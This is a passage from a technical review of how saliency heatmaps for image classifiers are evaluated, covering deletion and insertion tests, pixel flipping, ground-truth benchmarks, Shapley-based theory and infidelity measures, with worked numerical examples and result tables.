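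The ImageNet results show how much the average can differ from single comparisons. The gradient had the lowest score with the standard settings and with all three selected combinations, yet its average rank was the worst of the three methods (0.41, compared with 0.26 for LRP). The remaining combinations must have ranked it much lower.

Reporting an average over 18 combinations is clearly more honest than reporting the best one, but it has costs. It takes many more runs of the network, and somebody still has to decide which settings belong on the list. Every setting on the list also gets an equal vote, including any that are bad. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the ranks depend on which methods take part, too. Suppose A beats B under three settings out of five:

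- Under three settings the order is A, B, C.
- Under the other two it is B, C, A.

When only A and B are compared, A has the better average rank. When C is added, A's ranks add up to 4 and B's to 3, so B moves ahead, although nothing about A or B has changed.

### Sharp heatmaps and spread-out heatmaps

Deletion and insertion often disagree in a more predictable way. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) introduced an attribution method that hides random patches of a picture and uses a measure called HSIC to estimate the statistical dependence between the network's output and whether each patch is visible. The paper compared this HSIC method with RISE and nine others on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. RISE scored best in every insertion comparison below, and HSIC scored best in every deletion comparison.

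| Network | Deletion, HSIC | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, HSIC | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.481 | 0.554 |
| VGG-16 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.395 | 0.485 |
| EfficientNet | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.366 | 0.439 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.392 | 0.443 |

Novello and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the heatmaps. HSIC produces sharp heatmaps that mark the few patches whose loss makes the score drop at once. RISE's are more spread out, so insertion restores some of the object's surroundings early, which helps the network recognise it.

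To support the explanation, they varied only the grid that HSIC uses to divide the picture. A finer grid gives a sharper heatmap. Going from 6 by 6 patches to 10 by 10 improved the average deletion score on MobileNetV2 from 0.097 to 0.090 and worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. This is better evidence than the comparison with RISE, because the attribution method and the network stayed the same. It also fits the earlier finding that blurring a heatmap improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score. (The conflict has a mathematical explanation as well, which the next section gives.)

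The sharpest heatmaps, including those from integrated gradients, rank single pixels instead of patches. On EfficientNet, integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.078), but its insertion score was only 0.248, far below RISE's 0.439. Researchers would therefore recommend integrated gradients for this network if they reported only deletion, and RISE if they reported only insertion.

Novello and colleagues think deletion is the better test because the early steps influence the score most, and deletion starts from the real picture while their version of insertion starts from a black one. The argument is reasonable, though deletion also favours their own method. It supports only the early part of the deletion curve, because deletion ends with the same black picture that insertion starts from.

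The early part of the curve can also mislead. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues ran pixel flipping on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, filling the removed areas by simple inpainting. The score fell fastest at first with integrated gradients, but then levelled off. They connect this with adversarial examples, and note that LRP and occlusion did not have this problem. A tester who stopped early would therefore rate integrated gradients highly for something other than finding the evidence.

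### Scenes with a known answer

When versions of the test disagree, checking heatmaps against a known correct answer could show which version to believe. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes to provide that answer. Each scene shows three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because a program draws the scene, the pixels that belong to the sphere are known, and a good heatmap should mark them. This check removes nothing from the picture, so the network is given only the kind of image it was trained on.

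Each heatmap gets two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls on the right object. Rank accuracy is the share of the heatmap's K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The table gives averages for the questions about a single object that the network answered correctly.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
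|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Arras and colleagues point out that this contradicts the ROAR results, in which integrated gradients and guided backpropagation generally did no better than a random order. They blame ROAR's retraining for moving the test too far from the original network. Another reason may be that the two studies treated negative values differently. Arras and colleagues made all heatmap values positive before scoring, while Hooker and colleagues ranked by signed values in their main comparison and found that squaring the values first helped.

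This benchmark also depends on settings. Arras and colleagues tried many variants of each method and kept whichever scored best on the benchmark. For integrated gradients, the choice of reference image made a large difference. Both accuracies fell to 0.27 with a black reference, which the method's inventors had used. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy with the settings its inventors recommended. The table therefore shows how well each method can do when tuned against known answers, which isn't possible on ordinary photographs. LRP has also come first again on a test from its own developers, since Samek is one of its inventors.

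The known answer shows where the relevant information is, but the network may have used only part of it, or other information as well. Arras and colleagues mention shadows, which lie outside the object but could reveal its shape. A network might also determine whether a sphere is tiny by comparing it with its neighbours. To address this, they looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy rose slightly, to 0.87, and the order of the methods changed little. This supports the assumption that the network mostly uses the object.

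Questions that involve several objects have no single correct set of pixels, so the evaluation used several definitions of the relevant objects. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same across these definitions.

Rank accuracy brings back part of the problem with object outlines. A heatmap can score 1 only if its top K pixels fill the object exactly, so if a network recognised a cube by one corner, even a perfect heatmap would score below 1. Coarse heatmaps also score worse on small objects. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when Arras and colleagues kept only the questions about large objects.

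Their benchmark compares attribution methods, not perturbation tests. To find out whether deletion or insertion is more accurate, someone would have to run both on the same network and see which ranking is closer to the known one. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, bring the two approaches closer together with computer-generated birds whose parts can be left out. Drawing a bird without its beak leaves no grey square behind, so the change in the output is easier to interpret. But results for computer-generated birds or cubes may not carry over to networks trained on photographs.

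### Searching for the best score

Besides choosing test settings that favor a particular heatmap, an author can fix the settings and search for the heatmap that scores best. Yilun Zhou and Julie Shah discussed this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). They asked why anyone uses methods such as LIME, which don't aim for the best score on a removal test, if that score really represents the quality of an explanation.

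Trying every order is impossible, since even 49 patches can disappear in about 6 × 10⁶² different orders. Zhou and Shah used beam search, which builds the order one step at a time and keeps several promising beginnings instead of only the best one. The difference matters when features overlap. Take the score

f = 3 · max(a, b) + c,

with all three pixels at 1 and a replacement value of 0. Always removing the pixel that lowers the score most at that moment means starting with c, which gives the scores 4, 3, 3, 0 and an average fall of 1.5. Starting with a achieves nothing at first, but the order a, b, c gives 4, 4, 1, 0 and an average fall of 1.75. A beam search that keeps two beginnings finds the better order.

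The rankings that Zhou and Shah found by search performed strongly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* applies the same idea to the insertion and deletion tests on images.

One way to see this is as the proper use of an operational definition. Zhou and Shah describe defining an explanation and evaluating it as two sides of the same task, and on that view searching for the best order is legitimate. Arras and colleagues, who otherwise criticise perturbation tests, partly agree. They say that a test should ideally include the best order a search can find as well as a random one, and that the best order is itself a valid explanation. Including the best order would also make scores easier to interpret. A deletion score of 0.105 looks good if the best possible score is 0.10 and poor if it is 0.02.

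The other view is that a search exposes the weaknesses of the test, because it finds whatever lowers the score, which may not be the evidence the network used. When Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest mask that would destroy a prediction, they had to add several restrictions to stop the search from producing artefacts. A method that was never fitted to the test has less opportunity to exploit such weaknesses, so a good score from it is better evidence than the same score from a search.

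Insertion has a particular weakness when a network can reach a similar output by more than one route. For example, a network's score for "dog" might be the larger of two totals, one from the face and one from the fur. The face has 20 patches worth 0.5 each, and the fur has three patches worth 3 each. On the intact picture the face totals 10 and the fur totals 9, so the score comes from the face, and removing all the fur wouldn't change it. But an order optimised for insertion starts with the fur, because three patches of fur bring the score to 9, while three patches of the face bring it only to 1.5. The optimised heatmap does very well on the test by highlighting the fur, which didn't determine the original score.

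The insertion curve can't show this because it records only the network's output. To detect it, one would have to check whether the partly restored picture produces the same hidden activity as the intact one. In the example, this means checking whether u or v is larger at each step.

The fur really is enough for the network to output "dog", so someone who defines a good explanation as the one with the best score could defend the heatmap. Knowing what is sufficient for a label is useful, but it doesn't show how the network labelled this picture. This distinction matters most when users want to find out whether a network relied on the wrong thing. If the network had relied on a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, and a few patches of lung were enough to produce the same label, the heatmap with the best insertion score could leave the stamp out of its top ranks.

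A simpler check is to run the search with one replacement value and the test with another. If a ranking found with grey patches also does well with blur and inpainting, it probably reflects something that matters to the network. If its advantage disappears, the ranking mostly reflects how the network reacts to grey patches.

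## What theory has since been given for the test?

Experiments have shown that deletion and insertion tests often disagree, but not what either test measures. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) partly explained what they measure by giving an exact formula for the area under both curves. They remarked that the measure, introduced four years earlier by Petsiuk and colleagues, had received little theoretical analysis. Other researchers have worked out when a single ranking can do best on several tests at once, and some have replaced the tests with measures that start from a definition of a good explanation.

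### Main effects and interactions

If every pixel in a picture starts at its replacement value, a pixel's main effect is the change in the score when that pixel alone gets its original value back. If restoring two pixels together changes the score by more or less than the sum of their main effects, the difference is their interaction. Larger groups can also have interactions, which are the part of the score change that the effects of the smaller groups inside them don't account for. All these effects, plus the score of the fully replaced picture, add up to the score of the intact one.

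An interaction contributes to the score only while all of its pixels are present. In a deletion test it therefore counts until the first of its pixels disappears, and in an insertion test it starts to count only when the last of them returns. Let n be the number of pixels, Δᵤ the effect of a group u, and first(u) and last(u) the ranks of the group's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels. If both tests use the same replacement values, the n + 1 scores along each curve add up to

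deletion sum = Σ first(u) · Δᵤ

insertion sum = Σ (n + 1 − last(u)) · Δᵤ.

The sums run over all groups, including single pixels, for which first and last are the same. The score of the fully replaced picture counts n + 1 times in both. These sums rank heatmaps exactly as the usual areas do, because they differ only in scale and in how they count the end points, which are the same for every heatmap. The deletion formula also covers AOPC if removal continues to the end. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 patches, which limits the weight of any one effect to 101.

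One example is the classifier f = 3a + 4bc, with all three pixels at 1 and a replacement value of 0. Pixel a has a main effect of 3. Pixels b and c have no main effects, but they have an interaction effect of 4. Swapping b and c changes none of the sums, so there are only three cases.

| Order | Deletion scores | Deletion sum (lower is better) | Insertion scores | Insertion sum (higher is better) |
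|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 7, 4, 0, 0 | 11 | 0, 3, 3, 7 | 13 |
| b, a, c | 7, 3, 0, 0 | 10 | 0, 0, 3, 7 | 10 |
| b, c, a | 7, 3, 3, 0 | 13 | 0, 0, 4, 7 | 11 |

The order b, a, c is the best for deletion but the worst for insertion. Removing b alone eliminates all 4 points of the interaction, so a can be removed next, but restoring b adds nothing until c is also restored.

This probably explains part of the conflict Novello and colleagues found between their sharp HSIC heatmaps and the more spread-out ones from RISE. A sharp heatmap can do well on deletion by highlighting one patch in each important combination. Insertion requires complete combinations, and a heatmap that covers the surroundings is more likely to include them early. Novello and colleagues didn't measure interactions, so this is only a plausible reading of their results.

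### When Shapley values give the best order

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a popular way to divide a score among pixels. A pixel's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that pixel is restored, taken over every possible order of restoring the pixels. In the example, a always adds 3, so its value is 3. Pixel b adds 4 if c has already been restored and 0 otherwise. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so b's value is 2, and so is c's. In general, the Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the pixels involved.

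Ranking the example's pixels by Shapley value (3, 2, 2) gives the best insertion order but not the best deletion order. Hama and colleagues construct a case where ranking by Shapley value does not give the best insertion order. Three pixels have main effects of 3, 2 and 1, and the first two have a negative interaction, for example −1.5, because they partly repeat each other. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the second pixel ranks ahead of the third. But once the first pixel has been inserted, the second adds only 0.5 and the third adds 1, so inserting the third before the second raises the insertion sum from 11 to 11.5.

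They also prove that the Shapley order is the best one if the score is an increasing function of a sum with one term per pixel. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, meets this condition, although the conversion creates interactions of every size. A softmax over three or more classes generally doesn't meet it, even if the classifier is otherwise linear, because the probability of one class then depends on several weighted sums. Deep networks don't meet it either.

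These results give the tests only limited support. The area formula holds for any function, so it can't show that a better area means a more faithful heatmap. The Shapley result does show this if one accepts Shapley values as the right attribution, but only for models so simple that their weights are already a fair explanation.

The Shapley order can still do well outside the proven cases. Hama and colleagues tested neural networks that predict house prices in Bangalore and the results of electron collisions. They measured the area between each curve and a straight line joining its ends, where a larger area is better. On the house prices, KernelSHAP scored 0.628 for insertion, ahead of integrated gradients (0.572) and a random order (−0.020). For deletion, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were nearly level at about 0.42. These networks have at most 38 inputs, so the results are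 weak evidence about photographs with 50,000 pixels.

### What a random order scores

The formula also gives the average result of deleting patches in random order, which depends heavily on the classifier. Suppose the score is 1 while k particular patches are all present and 0 otherwise. The average height of the curve is then 1/(k + 1), which is a half for one patch and a tenth for nine. If any one of the k patches is enough to keep the score at 1, the average is k/(k + 1) instead, or nine tenths for nine patches.

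A deletion area of about 0.1, like those in the RISE paper, would therefore be no better than chance for one of these classifiers and excellent for the other. This is a strong reason to include a random order in every comparison, as Samek and colleagues did in their main experiment. Scattered removal lowered VGG-16's score so fast partly because it makes the picture unnatural, and the formula suggests a second reason, which is that scattered holes take a piece out of many combinations at once.

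The straight line that Hama and colleagues use is the right reference only when there are no interactions, because a random order then follows it on average. For 3a + 4bc, the line gives a sum of 14, while a random order averages 11.33 on both tests. A random heatmap would therefore seem better than the line on deletion and worse on insertion. Adding the two results cancels these errors, whatever the interactions. Hama and colleagues suggest doing this when the tests disagree.

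Their formulas also support this combination in a way they don't spell out. The combined result is the insertion sum minus the deletion sum, with each group weighted by n + 1 − first(u) − last(u). For a pair, this weight depends equally on both ranks, just as Shapley values split an interaction equally. If no interaction involves more than two pixels, the Shapley order therefore gives the largest possible difference. In the example, the difference is 2 for a, b, c, and 0 and −2 for the other two cases.

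This is probably the best theoretical support for measures that combine two removal orders, such as the one from Blücher and colleagues. It applies only when both orders use the same replacement values. It can fail when three or more pixels interact, because the weight does not depend on the ranks between the first and the last.

### Effects on artificial pictures

Every effect in the formula is relative to a replacement picture, so changing the replacement changes the effects. Hama and colleagues ran both tests on a photograph of an albatross, using one heatmap and four different replacements.

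| Replacement | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.981 | 0.740 |
| Mean colour | 0.663 | 0.187 |
| White | 0.366 | 0.175 |
| Black | 0.270 | 0.201 |

The choice of replacement values also affects how closely the insertion and deletion tests agree. In the collision data, Hama and colleagues replaced the values of one collision with those of another. When the second collision was similar but led to a very different prediction, KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion results had a correlation of 0.820. When they chose the second collision at random, the correlation was −0.276.

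One of these random pairs produced an insertion area of over 150 GeV, although the data contained only masses from 2 to 110 GeV. The network had given extreme outputs for artificial mixtures of the two collisions. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients both identified the features responsible, so both scored very well for explaining outputs on inputs that weren't real collisions. The formula treats such an effect like any other, so it can't show whether a network's score fell because the removed pixels mattered or because the picture became unnatural.

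### Can one ranking win everything?

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* proves that one order of insertion is best at every stage if the best groups of pixels are nested. The best group of a given size is the one that gives the highest score by itself, and the groups are nested if each contains the next smaller one. The order with the largest insertion area then produces each of these groups in turn.

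The classifier 3a + 4bc fails this condition. The best single pixel is a, with a score of 3, but the best pair is b and c, with a score of 4. The order a, b, c has the largest insertion area even though its top two pixels aren't the best two. An optimised heatmap therefore doesn't always show which ten per cent of the picture matters most, because optimising the whole curve may give a worse result at ten per cent.

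The paper also treats insertion and deletion as equivalent when they use the same replacement values. The paper's formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so this is consistent with the example.

A second theorem in the paper concerns how many readings the test needs. If the score lies between 0 and 1, averaging the curve at about 185 randomly chosen steps gives a result within 0.1 of the full average at least 95% of the time, even for a picture with 50,176 pixels. This justifies taking far fewer readings than there are pixels, at least for large differences between heatmaps. Getting within 0.01 could take a hundred times as many readings, and some published differences are smaller than 0.01.

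*DeepFaith* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that one explanation can be optimal on ten measures at once, including region perturbation, deletion and insertion. This claim cannot hold for every classifier if deletion starts with the top-ranked pixels and both tests use the same replacement values. For the classifier 3a + 4bc, the best deletion order is the worst insertion order. The claim can hold only under an assumption that excludes classifiers like this one, in which b and c count only when both are present. Pixels in a photograph are often like b and c, because they have to occur together to form an ear or a wheel.

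Even for a linear classifier, the best heatmap depends on how the tester removes pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that when removal means adding random noise to a pixel's value, gradient heatmaps are optimal for both deletion and insertion. Replacing pixels with zero instead makes the simplest form of LRP optimal. In the earlier example with the faint pixel a, where f = 3a + 2b + c, the best order for zeroing pixels was b, c, a. If the tester instead lowers each pixel by the same amount, say 1, f falls by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, so the best order becomes a, b, c, the order of the gradients.

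This result limits what Samek and colleagues could conclude from LRP's win over gradient heatmaps in 2015. The proof covers only linear models, but a test that can't compare the two methods neutrally on linear models is unlikely to do so on a deep network.

### Starting from a definition

Pixel flipping began as a procedure, and researchers later looked for the quantity it measures. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) worked in the opposite direction in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, starting with a measure they called sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every group of n pixels, the group's attributions add up to the fall in the score when the tester sets those pixels to zero. When the group is the whole picture, this property is called completeness.

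The example shows why this is hard to satisfy for every n.

| Group size | Fall in the score | Attributions of a, b and c that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 for a, 4 for b, 4 for c | 3, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 7 for a and b, 7 for a and c, 4 for b and c | 5, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 7 | Any three numbers that add up to 7 |

No heatmap can match all three rows, so testers draw random groups of a given size and compute the correlation between the falls and the summed attributions. The correlation can depend heavily on the group size. For example, the Shapley values 3, 2, 2 have a correlation of −1 with the falls for single pixels and +1 with the falls for pairs.

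Sensitivity-n improves on the 2015 tests by using the sizes of the attributions as well as their order, and by letting the tester choose the groups without looking at the heatmap. The tester can then use the same altered pictures for every method, instead of making solid holes for a smooth heatmap and scattered dots for a noisy one. These pictures are still unnatural, but equally so for every method.

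Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, generalised this idea. They treat a heatmap φ as a prediction of how the score will change. If I is a random perturbation subtracted from the picture x, the predicted fall is φ·I, the sum of each pixel's attribution times the change in that pixel. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

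INFD(φ) = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

A lower value is better. Yeh and colleagues also derive the heatmap that minimises it:

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I Iᵀ g(I)],

where g(I) is the gradient averaged along the straight line from x − I to x, as in integrated gradients. Since I·g(I) is exactly the fall f(x) − f(x − I), this is an ordinary least-squares regression of the falls on the perturbations. The formula requires the perturbations to vary enough for the matrix E[I Iᵀ] to have an inverse. If the perturbation is always the same, all the heatmaps that predict its effect correctly are equally good, and this amounts to completeness.

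Which heatmap has the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of perturbations. For 3a + 4bc, removing one pixel at a time with equal probability gives the attributions 3, 4 and 4, with an infidelity of zero. This heatmap ranks b and c above a, which is the worst order for deletion. If single pixels and pairs are all equally likely to be removed, the best attributions are 3.8, 2.8 and 2.8. If they must also add up to the full score of 7, they become 3, 2 and 2, the Shapley values. KernelSHAP is based on a weighted regression of this kind, and Sarpong and Commey list its equivalence to exact Shapley values among the known results.

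Infidelity replaces the 2015 procedure instead of justifying it. It comes with a definition of a good explanation and a proof of which heatmap is best under that definition, neither of which Bach and colleagues or Samek and colleagues gave. But someone still has to choose the perturbations, and the theorem holds even if they are chosen badly. The definition also assumes that an explanation should predict changes in the classifier's output by adding up the contributions of individual pixels, which may be the wrong requirement when pixels interact strongly.

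Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such definitions can contradict each other even for a well-behaved model. They compare infidelity with two measures from language processing, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which resemble single points on the deletion and insertion curves. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when all the other features are removed. Their model has four features, and restoring a feature never lowers its score. The table shows the results for three sets of attributions, using the top two features.

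| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set wins on one measure. None of this comes from noisy measurement or a shortage of test pictures, because the calculation is exact.

### What it means to remove a pixel

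Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods all simulate removing features and differ in only three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarise the results.

The same three choices describe a perturbation test: how to remove pixels, which model output to observe and how to summarise the results. RISE and the deletion test both set pixels to zero and observe the prediction, so they differ only in how they summarise the results. The framework doesn't show how much this overlap helps RISE on the test.

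Covert and colleagues connect removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that differ in only one respect and attributes any difference in outcome to it. The intuition behind pixel flipping therefore has a respected precedent. But the test satisfies Mill's condition only if the replacement value itself has no effect.

They also argue that only one kind of removal is consistent with the rules of probability. Suppose the tester keeps the pixels S and removes the rest. Conditional removal averages the score over the ways the rest of the picture could look, given the pixels that remain:

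v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Independent removal, which researchers also call marginal or interventional, draws the missing pixels from other pictures without checking whether they fit:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′_rest)].

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph never are.

If f is the probability of a class given the whole picture, then by the rules of probability, the probability given only part of the picture is the conditional average of f given that part. Covert and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, explanations that remove features by this averaging measure the information each feature carries. The analysis behind ROAD also deals with information, but it concerns what is revealed by the holes where pixels were removed.

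Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued for independent removal in 2019. In their view, an explanation of a model is a claim about cause and effect inside a program, and anyone can set the program's inputs separately, even when those inputs are correlated in the world. Conditional removal can credit an input that the program never uses.

Suppose pixels a and b are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the classifier is simply f = a. The picture has both pixels at 1. These are the deletion curves for the two possible rankings:

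| Order | Independent removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| b, a | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 |

With independent removal, the heatmap that correctly ranks pixel a first does better. With conditional removal, the two heatmaps tie, because the remaining pixel reveals the other's value. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0 with independent removal, and 0.25 each with conditional removal. For a user who wants to know whether a classifier relied on a hospital's stamp, independent removal gives the better answer in this example.

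The opposite case is also easy to construct. The classifier 101a − 100b gives the same result as f = a on every picture that can occur. Yet removing b independently raises its average score from 1 to 51, because half of the replacements create a picture with a = 1 and b = 0. Independent removal thus measures a huge effect of b on pictures that never occur. Conditional removal gives the same result for both classifiers. Which result is preferable depends on whether the explanation is supposed to cover the program or only its behaviour on realistic pictures.

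Each answer settles what to put in place of a removed patch:

- Independent removal calls for the same patch from many randomly chosen pictures. The tester runs the classifier on each version and averages the scores.
- Conditional removal calls for many plausible fillings that match the rest of the picture, again with an average over the scores. Inpainting with a single filling is a rough approximation.

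Neither answer leads to the uniform noise used in 2015. Noise is a form of independent removal, but it draws the replacement pixels from a collection of pure static instead of real photographs. A fixed grey draws them from a collection of one picture. Averaging the colours first is also unreliable, because the score of an average picture generally differs from the average of the scores unless the classifier is linear in the missing pixels.

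Janzing's argument supports the intervention in the 2015 procedure but implies that the replacement values should come from a different source. Covert and colleagues' argument would replace the procedure with a test of the information that pixels carry. That test is harder to run because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, and errors in a generative model used to approximate it would affect the result.

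### Recent proposals

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, tried to find out which qualities evaluation measures reward. Montavon and his co-author Klaus-Robert Müller had also worked on the 2015 comparison. The team put the heatmaps for all of a network's outputs in one matrix, one column per output, and scaled each column to add up to 1. They then computed the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

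A small σ₁ means that the heatmaps are stable, without large positive and negative values that cancel out. Large values for the others mean that heatmaps for different classes differ from each other. The combined score is

SSM = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁.

With two pixels and two classes, a method that always gives both pixels 0.5 has singular values of 1 and 0, so its SSM is 1. A method that gives all the credit for each class to a different pixel has singular values of 1 and 1, so its SSM is 1.41. A noisy method with the columns (11, −10) and (−10, 11) also distinguishes the classes, but its singular values are 21 and 1, so its SSM is barely above 1.

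Maess and colleagues varied the settings of LRP and SmoothGrad on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. They report that pixel flipping partially captures the trade-off between stability and sensitivity to the class, and consider this further support for existing evaluation methods. The support is weak because the matrix contains only heatmaps. If the second method in the example swapped its two heatmaps, so that each class's heatmap marked the pixel the classifier had used for the other class, the SSM would still be 1.41. Agreement with the SSM suggests that pixel flipping favours tidy, class-specific heatmaps, but not that it identifies faithful ones.

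Shanklin and colleagues instead explain why so many measures exist. They describe each measure by the altered inputs it compares, how it assesses the model's response to each one, and how it combines the assessments. For example, AOPC and comprehensiveness both assess each response by the fall in the score, but AOPC averages over many altered inputs and comprehensiveness uses only one. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it also changes the model.

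On this account, faithfulness means that an explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a heatmap doesn't come with a definite one. It might mean that the score depends on the marked pixels, that those pixels are sufficient for the score, or that its values predict the size of each change in the score. AOPC is a legitimate test of the first claim, under the particular kind of removal it uses. A poor AOPC isn't evidence against a heatmap used to make one of the other claims.

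This supports the operational defence of the 2015 procedure, but it also requires whoever uses the test to show that its settings suit the purpose of the explanation, which Samek and colleagues didn't do. Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit applications. The official interpretation of the rules gives two examples of how to find the main reasons for a refusal. One compares the applicant with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. Either average could serve as a justified replacement value. No such rule exists for photographs, so the tester has to choose a replacement colour and justify it.
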